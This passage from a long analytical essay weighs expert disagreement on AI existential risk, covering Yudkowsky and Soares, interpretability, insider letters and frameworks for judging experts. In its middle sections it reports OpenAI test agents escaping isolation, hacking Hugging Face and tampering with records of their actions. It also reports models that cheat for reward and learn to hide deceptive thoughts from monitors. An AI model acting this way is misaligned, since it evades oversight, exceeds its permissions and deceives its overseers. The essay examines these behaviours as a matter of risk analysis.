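In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat disagreement among experts as a further sign that the field is immature. Three scientists shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn about superintelligence, while the third, LeCun, dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine will operate. By contrast, they say, roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe.

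Immature scientific fields are usually safer. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because that requires understanding in detail how the bomb works. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine physicists who could grow bombs without knowing how they worked, and who made each explosion larger than the last. In this scenario, two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn that the radiation could kill many distant civilians and the other third call this ridiculous, a disagreement that would be a reason to stop.

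As the thought experiment illustrates, companies can build powerful AI models without first settling the basic questions. The comparison with the real Manhattan Project is weaker. The figure of 100 out of 100 is a guess at what the scientists would have said about the effects of a war fought with the weapons, whereas the dispute over AI is about whether the machine itself will do what its makers want. A fairer comparison would be with what the physicists thought, before the first test, about how the bomb itself would behave. Experts who fully understand their current machines may also disagree about machines that nobody has built.

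Even if the field is immature, that does not show which side is right. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that widespread disagreement does not establish the book's thesis, and say that readers have to weigh the arguments. But immaturity should also lower confidence in anyone's detailed predictions, including theirs. Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this in 2021. He asked whether Yudkowsky's central ideas about goal-directed reasoning were precise enough to predict anything, and requested examples of impressive advance predictions based on them. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test for such an abstract idea. He said that nobody would have asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful, and that the right question was how we know that the planets fit the mathematics.

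*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the company Mechanize's reply to the book, similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and vague theory and never set out their premises clearly. The complaint is somewhat reasonable against the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone, because that conclusion depends on much more than our ignorance. It is much weaker against the claim that we don't understand what we are building, which anyone can test by asking an engineer what a given number in a model does.

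### Skill without understanding

A competent AI researcher can know exactly how training changes a model's numbers, and be very good at choosing data and settings that make the model more capable, without being able to say why the finished model gave a certain answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The physics may be correct, but it does not explain what the gears do. Similarly, knowing all the arithmetic of training is not enough to know what the trained model's goals are.

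Mainstream researchers have also complained about the state of their craft. Willison (2018) quoted an article that compared AI researchers to medieval alchemists passing on hearsay. In that article, François Chollet, then at Google, said that people relied on "folklore and magic spells". Alchemists could often carry out and repeat real chemical procedures, but they were wrong about why the procedures worked.

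Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse AI companies of incompetence, which is a separate charge. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they compare the companies to banks that still make customers choose passwords full of symbols, years after the official guidance behind the practice was withdrawn. They suggest that good passwords presumably matter little to profits, or that the chief executives can't tell which expert to believe. They also mention that in 2025 outsiders quickly found ways to make ChatGPT leak private emails. These may be fair criticisms of the companies' security. But the banks failed to use an answer somebody already knew, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has the answer in AI, and replacing the staff with better people would not supply it.

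### Would early failures reveal what is missing?

Dewey's reply to the original argument still matters. If missing theory leaves AI exposed to many unknown problems, he thought some of those problems would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers who were thinking about advanced AI would notice them and could then work out the theory they needed. He did not think this was guaranteed, because the early failures might be too rare, come too late, or not point clearly to what was missing. He was also fairly sure that some kinds of failure, treacherous turns in particular, would not appear early, and he was unsure how researchers who weren't thinking about advanced AI would respond to the failures that did.

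Events since then support part of this. In 2025 Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The failure was early and public, and did fairly little damage. It also exposed a lack of understanding, because Musk said that adjusting the model's instructions hadn't worked and that the problem was in the underlying model. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, he planned to train new versions on cleaner data, which might improve the behaviour without anyone learning what had caused it. Similarly, developers have known for years that models make up answers, but *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, also from the supplement, says that no engineer is close to identifying exactly which mechanisms cause this or to removing them.

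The early failures have come, as Dewey expected, but they have not always led researchers to the missing theory. It is less clear how much that matters. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour, though the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. If that is right, developers can improve behaviour a good deal without a theory of what they are improving. But such measurements can't settle MIRI's worry, which is about conditions nobody has tried.

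Dewey also thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of than to follow MIRI's approach. A system trained this way would have to reach a very harmful decision through a series of steps that people endorsed. Language models, which learn from human writing and feedback, resemble this proposal more than most AI did in 2017. But Dewey contrasted it with training that rewards results and lets the reasoning develop however it will. The reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models is a partial return to that kind of training, so their success so far only partly supports his idea.

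### Engineering before theory

Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them. People used steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency in 1824. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has followed the same pattern. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory is now beginning to appear. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly and learn about others by studying what happens as networks become infinitely wide or deep.

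This history counts against the idea that builders always need theory first. Paul Christiano raised a further problem, with MIRI's preferred kind of theory, in the discussion under Dewey's post. MIRI's work drew on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express. Christiano said that this ideal has reliability problems much like those of machine learning, so a researcher who begins from theory still has to solve them. Another commenter answered that the flaws only show that Solomonoff induction is the wrong ideal and that researchers should look for a better one. The commenter may be right, but researchers can't build on a better ideal until they find it.

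When a steam boiler exploded, it could kill the people nearby, but the survivors could examine the pieces and build a stronger one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence that escapes control allows no second attempt. Adler's review of the book makes the same contrast with space missions. Even with precise engineering, rocket scientists can only approximate a Mars landing before they attempt it, and they sometimes crash, but they can pay to try again.

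The new theory would also have to cover a model's goals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* expects a "mechanics" of the learning process, which might one day let developers predict what sort of model a given training run will produce. That would help a great deal, but a theory that predicted only how fast a model learns or how many errors it makes would not be enough.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates how much work remains. It puts the total effort AI safety requires, in person-years, above that of the steam engine and probably below that of the Apollo programme, and gives a rough guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Its outlook is more hopeful than it would have been a few years earlier, because language models lack some of the properties people had feared, but it still considers the work unlikely to be finished in time.

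### How far interpretability narrows the gap

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is going on inside a trained model. They mostly study its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, and less often its weights. If they succeeded completely, the argument that the field does not understand what it is building would fail.

One demonstration from late 2024 impressed even Yudkowsky. Many models at the time gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had collected statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position inside a small model from Meta, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the Meta model gave the wrong answer, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a Bible, verse 9.11 comes after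 verse 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

This is good evidence because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answer changed as they would have predicted. Yudkowsky clapped at the end of the demonstration, but he observed that the same repair would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program. The Transluce team also started from a mistake that everyone could see, and finding the cause of a known error is much easier than finding a fault that has not yet appeared.

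Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has had success with a simpler tool called a linear probe. A probe checks the activations for a pattern, known as a direction, that goes along with a concept, such as a request being harmful. In the team's experiments, probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods, and in one reported result they were 99.9% accurate even when a jailbreak had got past the model's refusals. They also take little enough compute to run every time someone uses the model. So a developer can detect something important inside a model without understanding the rest of it. Deep Blue's engineers never had to do this, and Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Deep Blue tends to obscure the possibility.

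A probe needs examples to learn from, however. Researchers have plenty of harmful requests but no confirmed examples of a capable model patiently concealing its goals. To train a probe to detect such concealment, they would have to use models they had made deceptive themselves.

Estimates of how far the field has come are little more than impressions. Amodei has guessed that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how neural networks work. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to handling the big problems in AI. They would like to see it get a billion dollars, but since each new generation of models is much more complex than the last, they doubt the research will catch up at its current pace. Researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding, so this claim about the pace is hard to confirm or refute.

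Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that reading a model's thoughts would be enough. They point out that if researchers built an alarm that caught some of a model's deceptive thoughts, developers could train the model until the alarm stopped, but this might only teach it to hide those thoughts better. A company can reduce this danger by never training a model against the alarm. It would then have to find the cause of the deception some other way, or stop using the model until it could.

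## Worried insiders, and critics who would defer to neither side

Some of the most distinguished researchers in AI think their field is unprepared for what it is making, and a growing number of them work at the laboratories. Other critics trust neither the laboratories nor the people who warn of extinction, and think both overlook how organisations actually use AI.

### Established researchers who doubt their own field

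Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that AI researchers had been pursuing the wrong goal by giving machines fixed objectives, because a capable enough machine will sacrifice anything people care about that its objective leaves out. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned his research towards safety at about the same time.

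Laboratory staff found it harder to speak out. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to let staff criticize them openly over risks. The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The group complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The first 1,134 signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and they included Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research,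 and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI progress. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if one ever became necessary.

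OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed in 2026 were therefore agreeing with their company, without the risk of a quarrel that signers had faced in 2024. This makes the long list of names weaker evidence of personal conviction than it looks, although the chief scientists' signatures show that the worry had spread well beyond the safety teams.

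### From asking for brakes to asking to use them

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

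Amodei thought more powerful misaligned agents might, within six to 12 months, create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then getting companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and speed limits, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments. He did not want to halt training, but he believed even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

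In the same month, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others set out the evidence on self-accelerating research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Much of its case depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also supplies more research effort, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling in efficiency then comes sooner than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and below 1 it slows.

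Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But other obstacles may well slow it. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether it does. Training runs of three months or more could also slow progress. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they conclude that "relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared". They also report that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

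Paul Christiano was blunter in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto in November. In 2013 he had been one of the hopeful voices in Muehlhauser's collection. By 2026 he sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them.

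His reasons are directly relevant to iterative correction. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that current training produces models that want high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought none of the available fixes was reliable yet. He also thought the Hugging Face attack had unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He wanted development to slow down at once, and said of the laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

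### Deferring to people who say they are not ready

Someone who defers to these experts has to conclude that the experts do not have the problem under control. Similarly, a surgeon uses her expertise when she says an operation is beyond her, and the patient can believe her without believing that she could operate.

Insiders warn that safety is falling behind, yet their companies keep training more capable models. An outsider who wants to defer to them must therefore choose between their warnings, which favour a slowdown, and their decisions, which favour accepting the next model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally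 verifiable behavior and results". On this view, an outsider should believe the insiders about the danger but judge their companies by evidence outsiders can check, rather than by the insiders' word.

Someone who accepted the worried insiders' position would treat a loss of control as a real possibility within a few years. They would not accept a laboratory's assurance that its model is aligned, and they would support laws that let outsiders inspect the work and governments slow it. They might also work on alternatives to the laboratories' methods, as Christiano does. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail, but BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

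The insiders also have less authority on the remedy than on the danger. Their knowledge of how models go wrong doesn't help them predict whether the United States and China would both agree to slow down. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A limit on the pace of development would also be hard to enforce if, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, nobody can measure where the frontier is. Lambert still prefers "pacing" to a pause.

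### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records readings of the essay that range from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to far too timid. Anthropic and OpenAI were also ahead of nearly everyone else, so limits on the whole industry could protect their lead. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Safety groups have interests too. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Gizmodo observed that urgency helps some of them raise money, but thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

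These motives are real, but they explain only some of the warnings. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not selling shares in a laboratory. A company seeking investors also has good reasons not to tell them that systems like its own could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Self-interest better explains another part of Amodei's argument, that careful companies should keep building AI because otherwise humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would build it first. This conclusion lets Anthropic stay in business. An outsider can accept the warning and still ask for much better evidence that Anthropic should be the one to continue.

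Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, argues that Christiano undermines his own position by staying on the board. Christiano replies that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He may be wrong about that, but his decision to stay has little bearing on whether models learn to cheat.

A more serious objection is that the warnings rest on judgements nobody can check. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By November he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, and gave perhaps 20% for a wider set of outcomes in which misaligned AI stops people from going about their normal lives. These estimates cover somewhat different events, and he had a reason to be more worried, since a burst of AI results in mathematics in October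 had led him to raise his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds. Even so, a government could hardly base policy on an estimate that more than doubles in two months.

Experts also pick up such estimates from one another. Hinton used to say that AI might surpass people within ten years. After hearing Christiano speak of 18 months, he called the prospect "terrifying" and said he would tell a meeting of European leaders about it, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). His warning would rest on Christiano's estimate, so it shouldn't be counted as a second, independent one.

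### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not use these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is to rely on expert judgement. Forecasters earn trust through a record of many predictions that others can check, but nobody can build such a record on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are guesses, and that stating them as percentages makes them seem more authoritative than they are.

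Christiano agrees with much of this. He told his audience that no quantitative model or class of similar events could show whether the risk was 10% or 50%, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. The disagreement is about what to do without a reliable number. Christiano thinks his account of how models behave justifies slowing down now. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They would therefore reject drastic limits on AI development justified only by a high estimate of the chance of extinction.

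In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work as well as replace steam engines with motors.

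They also apply this to misalignment. People expect a system to prove reliable in less important decisions before they let it make important ones, so an AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to threaten everyone would normally fail long before it had the power to do so. Like Shah, they also think that limited permissions and monitoring can control a system that is not perfectly aligned. A treacherous turn would defeat the first safeguard, but they regard this as speculative and as a problem for ordinary engineering.

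Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated, with little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their review gives good reason to doubt that literature but less reason to dismiss the danger, because they searched in September 2024, before the 2026 incidents, and left out blogs and books, where much of the argument takes place. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the extinction agenda into US policymaking, although his firm had told the president that the black-box problem was "resolved".

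Critics who defer to neither camp do not always reach moderate conclusions. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction but supports a pause in AI development. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he also says he wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is concerned that a handful of companies will hold extreme power. If he is right, a system that does exactly what its developers intend could concentrate power further.

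### Safety as a property of use

System-safety engineers have a similar distrust. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and cannot be established by inspecting its parts separately. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the jolt of the legs unfolding had produced a false signal that the software registered as touchdown, causing it to shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The software met its specification, but the designers had not foreseen how the parts would act together.

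Engineers in this tradition begin with the harm they want to prevent. They work out which conditions could lead to it, decide who or what must prevent each condition, and ask how that control might fail. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the patient could die. Whether that happens depends on whether a pharmacist checks the original record, how rushed she is, and what the software shows her. The model's builder controls none of this and may not know that the hospital uses the model. Testing the model alone therefore cannot show that the hospital is using it safely. In 2023 the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made the related complaint that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment, even though a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people.

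Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the sender plans to advertise a product or steal passwords. They would put more of the defence in email filters and other software that can detect how someone uses the message.

A third person persuaded by these critics would give little weight to anyone's estimate of the probability of doom and would not treat a laboratory's test results as proof that a product is safe. They would ask who uses a system and what happens when it fails. They might work on incident reporting, on defences against fraud and cyberattacks, or with the regulators who already oversee hospitals and banks.

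But this approach depends heavily on the outside world being slow to adopt AI, and a laboratory can adopt its own models almost immediately. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If research inside a few companies accelerates as they fear, slow adoption by hospitals and banks might not slow that research at all. Policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible might then be far too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an intelligent system still needs time to run experiments, obtain materials and satisfy regulators before it changes much outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues accept that such delays are possible, but they think an uncontrolled system might do serious harm without anyone having to adopt it.

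The Hugging Face attack also complicates the claim that builders do not control how people use their models, because no customer was involved. OpenAI had built the agents, chosen their task and set up the environment they escaped from, so it was responsible for the whole system in Leveson's sense. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to run some tests of automated AI researchers on isolated networks, a control that a system-safety engineer would recognise.

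## When an expert's judgement deserves weight, and how much

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed about most of the evidence on professional judgement. They had expected to disagree, but their earlier findings came from different kinds of work. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which confident people, including professionals, made predictable mistakes. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually without comparing options.

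### Regular environments and useful feedback

Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition: a cue brings back something from the expert's memory that answers the question. This can only work if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and learned of several signs that were not yet in the medical literature.

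The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed highly educated experts for years and found that their long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the complexity of large historical developments, which they think nobody can forecast far ahead.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one reported case, an early 20th-century doctor often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

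Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert has this kind of skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of the disagreement about experts to the tasks researchers chose to study. Researchers who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while those who admired experts had studied people who work on more static subjects such as physics. In his comparison, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Experts tended to do well when their problems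 recurred and could be broken into parts, and when they got feedback.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because each job involves several tasks. An auditor can be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Asking whether AI researchers are reliable at a particular task is therefore more useful than asking whether they are reliable in general.

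### Three tasks of an AI researcher

An outsider has little reason to second-guess specialists when they predict the loss of a training run, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. Researchers can fit the curve to small runs, extend it to a large one, and soon find out whether they were right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

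Predicting how a model will behave in use is harder. Millions of people use the models, so developers get an enormous amount of feedback, but mostly about faults that users notice. Each new model also differs somewhat from the last, and Shah thinks small changes late in training can have large effects on its tendency to misbehave. Researchers probably have real skill at predicting common failures, such as made-up answers, but much less at predicting rare ones. Weather forecasters are similarly better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. A developer who trains a model until a fault stops showing may also be in the typhoid doctor's position, because the training will seem to have worked even if the cause of the fault remains.

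Nobody has practice judging the risk from a system more capable than any yet built, and the first clear feedback might be a catastrophe. Researchers would see safe releases today whether their methods work in general or only on weaker systems. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term problems but become overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. A researcher who has released several well-behaved models could easily make this mistake. Yudkowsky has thought about superintelligence for more than two decades, but he has had no feedback on how such a system behaves either.

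These conditions concern intuition, but people can also know things by reasoning from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century away without having practised on that eclipse. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave, so an expert's standing adds little to a judgement about it, and the judgement has to rest mainly on the argument for it.

Researchers do get feedback on some parts of the question. They can measure how quickly capability is growing, or how often a monitor catches a model they have set up to misbehave. It makes sense to defer to them on those parts and to be more careful when they draw conclusions about superintelligence from them. Kahneman and Klein also observe that people in fields with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as structural engineers, tend to know the limits of their competence. By that standard,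 a researcher who declines to give an assurance about superintelligence deserves more trust than one who gives it readily.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An outsider may still have to choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use without becoming an expert: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, the ratings and credentials each expert has received from qualified judges, each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's past record. We can use this list to compare laboratory researchers who expect iterative correction to work with critics, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect it to fail.

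Novices often can't check the technical steps in an argument, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence of expertise, though he warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. The critics do better than Amodei on this test, if Mowshowitz is right that Amodei hardly explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely. They aren't clearly better than Shah, who answers many objections in detail and says where he has no answer. They are weaker on their boldest claim, that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. When Ngo asked for successful predictions from the theory behind this claim, Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test.

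Agreement from other experts does not clearly favour either camp. Many prominent researchers, inside and outside the laboratories, say the danger is serious, which counts against dismissing it. But a researcher can think the danger is serious without believing that the laboratories' methods are bound to fail.

The laboratories have the stronger credentials, since they employ many of the people who developed today's methods and Yudkowsky has no university degree. But a doctorate or senior post in machine learning shows that someone can build and study models, and no institution certifies the ability to judge superintelligence. The three researchers who won the Turing Award for deep learning disagree about superintelligence.

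Conflicts of interest count more heavily against the laboratories, whose staff may own shares in the company they are judging. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 5% of those sponsored by drug companies and 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. The critics have interests too, since they depend on donors and readers who take the danger seriously. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice can hardly detect it and so cannot tell how much weight the experts' agreement deserves. Both groups could have such a bias, since people who join a laboratory have usually already decided that building AI is worthwhile, and people who join MIRI have usually decided that it is extremely dangerous.

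Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. Most people can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether a forecast was right. Outsiders can check many of the laboratories' predictions about capability in the same way. Neither camp can have a record on superhuman AI, so a novice has to rely on forecasts about nearer questions, which may not test the same skill.

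On this evidence, a novice has good reason to believe laboratory researchers about what their models can do and to discount their assurances about safety, but much less reason to adopt the critics' near-certainty.

### Counting experts who think alike

A long list of experts is less impressive if they all got their opinion from the same place. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing the followers repeat his claim tells a listener nothing new, because they would have repeated it even if it were false. More precisely, suppose expert X believes a claim H. The agreement of a second expert, Y, adds support only if

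P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's examples is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that some followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, in which case their choice is itself evidence.

Most experts are neither fully independent nor blind followers, and a standard statistical formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If we average their estimates, their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but the mistakes they share do not. If the variance of each expert's error is σ², the variance of the average is

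σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m fully independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the number of independent experts the group is worth. With 100 experts and r = 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

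A group of any size carries no more weight than 1/r independent experts. At r = 0.3, the 1,134 people who first signed "Pacing the Frontier" would count for barely more than 100 of them. Adding one equally reliable expert with unrelated errors to those 100 would provide more information than adding the other 1,034 signatories.

Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But these researchers read the same papers, use similar methods and often work for the same few companies. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* argues that experts in general usually rely on correlated cues, and that the most useful new opinion is accurate but as unlike the others as possible. This is a reason to value intellectually independent safety work, provided it is reasonably accurate. It is also a reason to be cautious about small, close-knit groups of critics, because ten people who learned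 to think about AI from the same few essays might be worth less than two independent experts.

### Levy's objection

To use the formula, an outsider needs some idea of r, which requires knowing who relies on whom and whether they are right to. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this takes expertise, because all scientists depend on one another and the right amount of dependence differs between fields and even within them.

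He objects to Goldman's other tests for similar reasons. A well-prepared debater can seem more convincing than a better scientist. In lasting disputes, both sides usually have people with excellent credentials, accuse each other of bias, and disagree about what counts as a past success. When a test gives a clear answer, people have usually applied it already and the dispute has ended.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field judges a question in another. Levy thinks novices who try to settle a dispute between experts do much the same thing, with even less knowledge. In his view, people use tests like Goldman's to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will be impressed by Hinton's Turing Award, while someone who trusts successful companies may be more impressed by what Amodei has built. The comparison between laboratories and critics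 is open to this objection, since one needs to know a good deal about how shares and donations affect research to say, for example, that shares distort judgement more.

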